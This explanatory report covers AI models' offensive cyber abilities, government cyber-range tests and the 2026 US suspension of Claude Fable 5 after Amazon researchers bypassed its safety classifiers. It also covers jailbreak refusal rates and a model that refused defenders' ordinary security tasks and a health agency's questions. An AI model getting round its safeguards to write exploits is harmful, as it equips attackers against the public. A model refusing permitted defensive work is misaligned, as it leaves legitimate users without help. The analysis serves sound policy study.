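# Security Researchers, AI Laboratories and Governments: Setting Limits on What AI Models May Do

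## What is being limited, and where a limit can be placed

Some software mistakes let an outsider read private data, take over an account or stop a machine from working. Specialists have looked for these flaws for decades, some to fix them and others to profit from them. General-purpose AI models can now do a good part of this work. The skill is dual use, meaning it can be used for both protection and attack. The dispute is over how much of it to make available, to whom, and who should decide.

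Security researchers want the strongest models available for finding flaws so that somebody can fix them. AI laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI want to sell their models widely without equipping criminals. Governments want to prevent attacks on their citizens and infrastructure and to stay ahead of rival states.

### From flaw to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. Researchers find vulnerabilities by reading source code, by taking apart programs when they don't have the source code, or by feeding a program malformed input until it malfunctions. A crash shows that the program has a flaw, but not that an attacker could use it. So the researcher writes a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real and exploitable. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain access or cause damage.

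Even a working exploit may be far from enough for an attack. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company's test of an OpenAI model, the model found a memory flaw in a common browser and wrote an exploit that ran its own instructions inside the browser's process. But Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a walled-off area that normally confines this process and gives it little access to the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, an attacker would also have needed a way out of it.

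A researcher who wants the flaw fixed reports it privately to the software's maintainers, gives them time to write a correction (a patch), and publishes only afterwards, a process called coordinated disclosure. A flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about is called a "zero-day" because they have had no days to fix it. Anthropic points out in a description of its cyber safeguards that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch itself. It nonetheless holds that defenders gain more from disclosure than attackers do, and it cites the US government as taking the same position. The gain depends on how quickly people install the patch, because it protects only the machines that have it.

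Some defensive work looks just like an attack. In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to break into its own network and explain how they did it. The testers steal passwords, take over accounts with broader access and move from machine to machine, as a criminal would. The difference is the owner's permission, usually given in a contract listing the systems the testers may touch.

Incident response begins when an intruder gets in. Responders work out what the intruder reached, shut them out and restore the damaged systems. They may also have to analyse malicious software. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that helps organisations under attack, received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Of those, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally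 significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing application, an attack on a remote-access service, a phishing message, or the misuse of a valid account. Phishing and account misuse don't require a software flaw, so a model's ability to find vulnerabilities is relevant to only some of these incidents.

### One request, five places to stop it

Suppose a user pastes in some code and types "check this program for security flaws". The user may maintain the program, or may want to rob a company that runs it. The request is worded the same either way. Someone can stop it at any of five points.

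The laboratory acts earliest, when it trains the model. It can leave certain material out of the training data so that the model never learns a skill, or it can let the model learn the skill and then train it to refuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data worked well on biological models, but that fine-tuning (further training by someone who holds a copy of the model) might undo the effect. Security skill is probably harder to filter out, since so much of it is ordinary programming knowledge. Refusal training is more practical but imperfect. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but about one request in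 twelve still succeeds.

A classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. The laboratory sets its boundaries. Anthropic described its own in detail after it restored Claude Fable 5, the model whose suspension in June 2026 brought much of this dispute into the open. The classifier sorts requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The request to check a program could land in any of the last three:

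- If the user already knows the flaw and wants it fixed, the request is benign.
- If the program contains flaws that other available models or tools can find, the request is low-risk. Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin.
- If the program contains a flaw that other widely available models would miss, finding it is high-risk, and Anthropic aims to block it.

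The right answer therefore depends on what the code contains, which may be unknown to everyone until the model has looked.

The laboratory can also consider who is asking. OpenAI has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. Conversely, trusted access gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards than the public one. Anthropic says it will block penetration testing on Fable 5 until it can better limit such work to people it knows to be legitimate. The block also applies to testers with signed contracts, because Anthropic has no good way to check the contracts.

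The laboratory first has to decide whether to release the model at all. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, and SecurityWeek reports that this rating requires additional safeguards before release. OpenAI says that in its tests Astra found two zero-days on its own and chained several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. Astra also had a perfect score on ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that this benchmark gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit. If the laboratory releases a model but runs it on its own computers, it can later tighten the classifier or close an account. It gives up both options if it publishes an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download.

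The last point where a limit can be placed is the law, which governments control. Most countries make it a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission, whatever tool the intruder used. These laws deter users and punish them afterwards, but they do not block a request to a model. Governments can also regulate the laboratory by requiring tests and safeguards or by imposing export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require model developers, companies that host models, businesses that build on them, and users to secure the systems they control.

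So the laboratory controls four of the five points, although a company that offers the model through its own service can add checks.

### What a model can do and what it will do

Most of these measures don't change what the model is able to do. Refusal training, classifiers and account checks limit permission, meaning what the model will do for a given person in given circumstances, so a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. Limiting ability requires removing the skill, for example by filtering the training data.

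The difference matters when a safeguard fails, because a jailbreak can give an attacker a skill the model withholds but not one it lacks. Limits on ability therefore seem to protect better against jailbreaks, but they also restrict defenders. Over two weeks in 2026, engineers and security staff at AISI used a range of leading models to search a test copy of their own research platform for configuration mistakes, and they found and fixed several real ones. A model without the skill to find weaknesses would have been no use to them. Limits on permission could let a laboratory allow one person to use a skill and refuse another, if it can tell them apart.

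The distinction also matters for reading test results. Evaluators measuring what a model can do switch off its safeguards, so their results show what the safeguards have to block rather than what a member of the public will get by asking.

### What changed in 2026

AISI tests ability partly with short, self-contained tasks, such as taking a program apart to find its weakness. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need to do it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then calculates the longest task, in expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability within a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

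In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. Over a year, the length would almost triple at the slower rate and grow almost sixfold at the faster one. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

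The estimate is less reliable at the top of the range than in the middle. The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test could not measure that model's limit.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range,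 "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model began with a foothold inside. AISI said its evidence did not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a later, harder test on a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

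Zero Energy resolves only part of the doubt about defended systems. Its machines ran automated protection, but no security team was watching or responding. AISI had turned off one important Windows defence for technical reasons, and the network had no cloud services, which is unusual today. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first having to break in, though they still had no login credentials. This is a serious flaw, because getting inside is a large part of a real intruder's job.

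AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*) and notes that larger budgets, better tools or a human guide could all improve the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results are neither proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes both points). The two statements are compatible because AISI was describing the models and Haigh was describing the organisations they might attack. Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly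 sees.

Those models are closed, so OpenAI can still decide who uses them and for what. How long that control will matter depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a similar figure. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Anyone who downloads one will be able to run it without its maker's classifier or account checks.

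## What researchers, laboratories and governments each stand to gain or lose

Every decision about who may use a model for security work leaves some people better off and others worse off. A party's interest in a limit is what the party gains or loses from it. Its position is what it says should happen, and its expertise is what it knows about the matter.

A company that sells penetration tests has expertise in how intruders move through a network. It may take the position that laboratories should reserve their strongest models for vetted firms. If it expects to be one of those firms, it also has an interest in the rule, which would hold back its cheaper competitors, though its argument might still be right.

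### Researchers

Security researchers came close to a common position in June 2026, after US government restrictions led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook who organised the letter, said the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. People who agree that defenders need good models can still have different interests.

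Independent bug hunters earn part of their living from bug bounties, payments that companies offer for reports of flaws. A strong model lets a hunter check far more code, but it does the same for every other hunter, and the company can run the model itself before it pays anybody. An independent hunter therefore gains most from access that others lack, and probably loses most if laboratories vet people for access based on their employer.

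A corporate security chief wants a model that will find weaknesses in the one organisation they protect, and wants intruders not to have it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued that any fix for the problem reported in Fable 5 would make the model less useful to defenders. Some security chiefs might accept that loss. A factory that can patch its old machines only once a year has more to fear from a well-equipped attacker than a software company that can patch overnight.

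Open-source maintainers, often unpaid, look after code that anyone may use, and they receive the reports of flaws in it. Even a mistaken report takes time to check, so a model that finds flaws quickly but refuses to help test fixes could leave maintainers worse off. They may want loose limits on repair work and care much less about the limits on finding flaws.

Vendors of security products can gain from limits on what public models may do. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that supplies the company's restricted models to consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and to security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. These partners use the models in their own products and services, and their customers do not get direct access. OpenAI argues that this brings the models to organisations that could not run such a system themselves,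 which seems right for a small hospital with no security staff. The programme also lets partners sell something that firms outside it can't offer, and this advantage would be smaller if the public model did the same work.

### Laboratories

Anthropic's finances are unusually visible because it went public in November 2026. It filed its prospectus on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An updated filing gives $33.2 billion for the nine months to 30 September (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

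Whether Anthropic makes money depends on the measure. For the first half of 2026 Nolan gives three:

- The net loss was $80.7 billion. Of this, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, because notes that investors can convert into shares had risen in value.
- The operating loss, which leaves out that charge, was $693 million.
- Without share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts, Anthropic counts a profit of $1.6 billion.

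The operating loss is the best guide to how the business itself is doing, because it includes the real cost of paying staff in shares. Companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so these figures are more reliable than the earlier leaked ones. But they cover the whole business and do not show how much of it comes from security work.

Anthropic must also pay three cloud companies for computing capacity even if it leaves some of it idle. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Google is due at least $114.5 billion by the end of 2033, Amazon $110 billion by the end of 2036, and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Together that is about eight times its revenue for those nine months. The commentator thezvi's own tally, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The share sale raised $81.3 billion,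 as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports, so Anthropic can afford to delay a release. But it has to keep paying for computing while it holds back a finished model to improve the safeguards, which gives it a strong interest in releasing the model.

Anthropic also has an interest in looking careful. In June it said that Fable 5's safeguards were so strong that many users had complained about them. A reputation for caution can attract customers who worry about misuse and help the company keep staff. Anthropic warned investors that employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. On the day the shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according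 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise will be tested when delay is expensive. thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Enforcing the rules can cost a laboratory money. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine months' revenue, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate covers breaches of every kind, and cyber misuse may be a small part of them. Still, a laboratory that searches harder for misuse will find more customers to turn away. But misuse can lead to lawsuits, bans and the loss of more cautious customers.

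Some limits protect the laboratory rather than the public. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic covertly restricted the model's use for AI research when it released Fable 5, then withdrew the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* says the restrictions targeted users whom Anthropic suspected of trying to replicate its technology. A company may have good reasons to guard against copying, but a user who is refused cannot easily tell whether the limit is meant to stop an attack or a competitor, and cannot tell at all if the limit is covert.

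Laboratories can use restricted models to earn money from capabilities they won't release to everyone. OpenAI, for example, can sell its partners work that its public model refuses to do. Laboratories also compete, so a rule that harms one may help another. A government ban on Anthropic frees contracts for OpenAI, and a rule requiring every maker to monitor its users would harm makers of open-weight models most.

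### Governments

Government interests also vary by office. The White House takes the blame if American companies suffer a large attack or if China gets ahead. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model moved the Trump administration from aggressive deregulation towards caution. The White House had hoped that American companies and agencies would use such models to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools. That plan requires giving defenders wide access to the models, but the fear of an attack is a reason to restrict access.

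Commerce officials, who administer export controls, have to weigh American laboratories' foreign sales against the chance that a rival state will misuse what it buys. Legislators give other officials their powers and want to be able to check how those officials use them. Legislators also answer to voters, including laboratory employees and people whose local hospital has lost its records to an extortion gang.

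Defensive cyber agencies gain whenever somebody finds and fixes a flaw, but an intelligence service may lose, because a patch closes any zero-day it was using to enter foreign networks. Such a service would like to have the strongest model but would have mixed feelings about every maintainer having it too.

Sometimes one organisation has an interest in both spying and defence. The US National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive systems. According to news reports from April 2026, it had begun deploying Mythos, but it was unclear from the reports which of these two jobs the model was for. In Britain, the NCSC, which helps the victims of attacks, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

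### When the government wanted fewer limits

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to drop restrictions on military use. The most detailed public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibition existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see what the department did with the model or block any of it.

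In autumn 2025 the defence department asked for a new term that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the concerns understandable but said that the department had other suppliers and that none of them would hold a veto over it.

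On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply the model without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

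After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth's department issued the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, the under-secretary who had written the memo justifying it sent Amodei a draft contract and told him they were "very close". By April, White House officials were discussing with Anthropic how the government might use Mythos.

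The courts have split. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which requires an adversary. The department had also designated Anthropic under a different statute, which covers a risk from "any person". An appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It found that the cause was the refused contract term, not the company's advocacy. The vote was two to one, and Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

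The department's best argument was that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court found this concern reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The district court gave a less alarming account of what seems to be the same incident. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, whose safeguards were not designed for its work, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Even so, a commercial safeguard that blocked legitimate work at a health agency became evidence for excluding the company from military contracts.

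By refusing, Anthropic lost its main agreement with the department, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is less than 1% of the revenue the company later reported for nine months of 2026. The ban on dealing with military contractors was a far greater threat, because many large companies do some business with the military. The department had to replace a product it liked. MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June.

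That same month the government wanted stricter limits on Fable 5. The two demands are compatible if officials want few restrictions on their own use of a model and many on everyone else's. But they make it hard to describe the government as simply favoring caution and the laboratory as simply favoring release.

### Who pays for a bad limit

The costs of a mistake do not all fall on whoever set the limit.

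| Party | If the limit is too strict | If the limit is too loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent researchers | Lose work to people with vetted access | Face more competition for the same bounties |
| Open-source maintainers | Miss flaws and get less help with patches | Receive more reports than they can check, with less time before an attack |
| Corporate security teams | Leave weaknesses in their own systems | Face better-equipped intruders |
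| Security vendors | Lose customers if they lack vetted access | Lose the advantage of exclusive access, though more attacks may raise demand |
| Laboratories | Lose customers to less restricted rivals | Face lawsuits, bans and a damaged reputation |
| Defensive cyber agencies | See fewer flaws fixed | Have more incidents to handle |
| Military and intelligence services | Risk a refusal during an operation | See adversaries gain the same tools |
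| The public | Relies on software with flaws that nobody found | Suffers thefts, fraud and failed services |

The public suffers the harm whether limits are too loose or too strict, and has the least say in setting them. Harm from loose limits is easier to notice, because investigators can sometimes trace an attack to a particular model, and then people know whom to blame. When a model refuses to look for a flaw and a criminal finds it a year later, nobody is likely to connect the two events. An official or a laboratory that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to choose the stricter limit, even where the looser one would prevent more harm.

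### Does an interest discredit an argument?

Amazon is a hard case because it has so many interests. In June 2026 its researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The company called administration officials to share a report on the workaround, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and the government then imposed restrictions. Some observers asked why a major investor in Anthropic would do this.

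As an investor, Amazon had a great deal to lose. Press reports disagree on how much it has invested. Hindustan Times' article on the cloud partnerships gives about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more to come, while NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* gives $13 billion with an option on another $20 billion. Both total $33 billion, so they may differ only in how they count one $5 billion instalment. The value of the stake is less certain. Fortune (2026) cites an April filing that put it at about $74 billion, but *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differ by $15.7 billion. Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the quarter before the suspension (Fortune, 2026).

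Amazon also supplies Anthropic with chips and data centres and sells Claude to its own cloud customers. It loses sales when a model becomes unavailable, but it could also suffer if someone misused a model it had sold. TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban* notes that Amazon has its own AI products and investments in rival firms. A setback for Anthropic might help those. Amazon owns a large share of Anthropic but has no votes or board seat that it could have used to delay the release.

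These interests conflict, so anyone explaining Amazon's conduct by its interests can pick whichever fits. It is also unclear whether the company acted on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) notes a report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share details.

Amazon's claim that the bypass worked is well supported, because Anthropic confirmed it and trained a new classifier to block the bypass. The confirmation is strong evidence because Anthropic had good reason to deny the flaw if it could.

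The claim that the bypass threatened national security is much weaker. Anthropic said every other model it tested, including older and smaller ones, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. This conclusion suited Anthropic, so it needs support from elsewhere. Stamos said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, and Moussouris, who had seen a copy of the report, said the prompts were meant for defensive work. Both want defenders to have capable models, so they are not neutral either. Someone with no stake could settle the point by running the same prompts on the other models.

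No test of a model will reveal Amazon's motive, so a reader has more reason to consider what the company stood to gain. The motive matters for judging whether Amazon chose a fair way to report the flaw or left out anything that would have made it look less serious, but it does not affect whether the bypass worked.

According to The Decoder, executives of other technology companies joined Amazon in warning the administration. Their agreement strengthens the warning if they had run their own tests, but adds very little if they were repeating what Amazon had told them.

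## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

US officials doubted Anthropic's control over who was using its strongest models even before Amazon's warning. In April 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets chosen organisations use the model to find and patch flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the programme's growth from 12 American technology and financial firms. Some 40 more American software companies joined after Anthropic consulted security agencies. The administration then approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others.

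One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The company named in news reports denied any such link. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this case, a couple of weeks before imposing them. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the firm without needing the threat. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's report may have settled an argument already under way.

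### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* describes classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When a classifier blocked a request, the system passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic said this happened less than 5% of the time.

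In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards. Testers from the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours trying to break them. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would still be possible. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

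*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported on 10 June that security researchers had complained almost at once. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, people who worked in security wrote online that they couldn't get Fable 5 to do basic defensive tasks. So on the second day, the main public criticism was that the limits were too strict.

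Meanwhile, Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. That evening and the next morning, at least five other companies called officials, Axios reports.

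On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off.

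### What the directive required

Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the terms from a copy that Bloomberg News saw. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence from the Commerce Department to supply either model to any other country, or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

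The letter also covered "deemed exports", a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it. A Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office would have needed a licence, just as a customer in Toronto would. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) classes the letter as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence. Lawyers disagree about whether export-control law covers a model that people use remotely.

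The directive did not forbid Americans to use either model, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced a shutdown for all customers. The company later explained that it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The practical explanation seems sufficient, because the order took effect immediately and a single foreign user could have put Anthropic in breach. Officials had also spent that day asking the company to remove the models altogether.

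An order about foreign nationals therefore also cut off American defenders, including Glasswing partners whom Anthropic had chosen for defensive work. Anthropic's other models stayed available. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

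### The open letter and the negotiations

Alex Stamos's open letter had over 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*. Fortune (2026) counted more than 125 on 16 June, and the total soon approached 150. The signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, the former NSA AI officer Vinh Nguyen and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos.

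The signatories said OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's other models and the Chinese model Kimi could all do what had caused the alarm, so the directive had taken the best tools from defenders without stopping attackers. They also wanted future rules to come from an open democratic process informed by scientific research.

The number of signatories is weak evidence about the bypass itself. Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, wrote that the other signatories had not. They were much better placed to judge how losing the models would affect defensive work, because many of them do or manage that work every day.

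Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts believe no laboratory can currently build. Two days later, reports emerged of a possible deal in which the two sides would develop a way to judge the severity of future jailbreaks.

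On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, because they could check a list of organisations but not the whole public. The same day OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners.

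The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

### The government's case

The administration said little in public about its reasons, so accounts of them come mostly from anonymous officials and later testimony. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists unauthorised Chinese access, Jassy's warning and a general fear of cyberattacks among the reported causes.

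Together, these worries make a serious argument. Anthropic itself had said that the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was such a model, and only its safeguards kept the public from using those skills. Within days of its release, Amazon's researchers got past some of the safeguards, and another researcher claimed to have done the same. Officials reportedly concluded that if people in the United States could do this, foreign adversaries could too.

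Officials had reason to worry even if Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves, because a technique that unlocked something minor on Thursday might unlock something worse a week later. Anthropic assured them otherwise, but it was selling the model and had recently given Mythos to a firm they distrusted. A suspension was also reversible, unlike an exploit that a foreign intelligence service had already built. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or paused access.

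This is a good argument for a short pause to let someone independent test the bypass, but a weaker one for the directive, which treated a British hospital the same as a Russian spy and left Americans legally free to use the model. The directive also did not restrict competing models. An official said these did not reach the level that Mythos had set. That may be true of their full abilities, but the relevant comparison was to Fable 5 with some of its safeguards bypassed.

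By mid-July the government had not published a technical evaluation to support its decision. Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason, and Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had offered it only verbal evidence. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked for:

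- the evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision, and who had prepared them;
- whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them to the same standard;
- when officials first raised their concern with Anthropic, and whether they gave it a chance to fix the problem;
- what would persuade the department to lift the controls.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary whose bureau administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. He also said that no other department had conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

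Some secrecy was reasonable in June, because a detailed account of a working bypass could have helped attackers. That reason for withholding the evaluation became much weaker after Anthropic blocked the technique, and officials could have published the conclusions without the method.

### The case against the directive

Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and argued mainly that the bypass gave nobody an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. After two weeks of review, it said that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In the company's view, the bypass had reached only into the safety margin.

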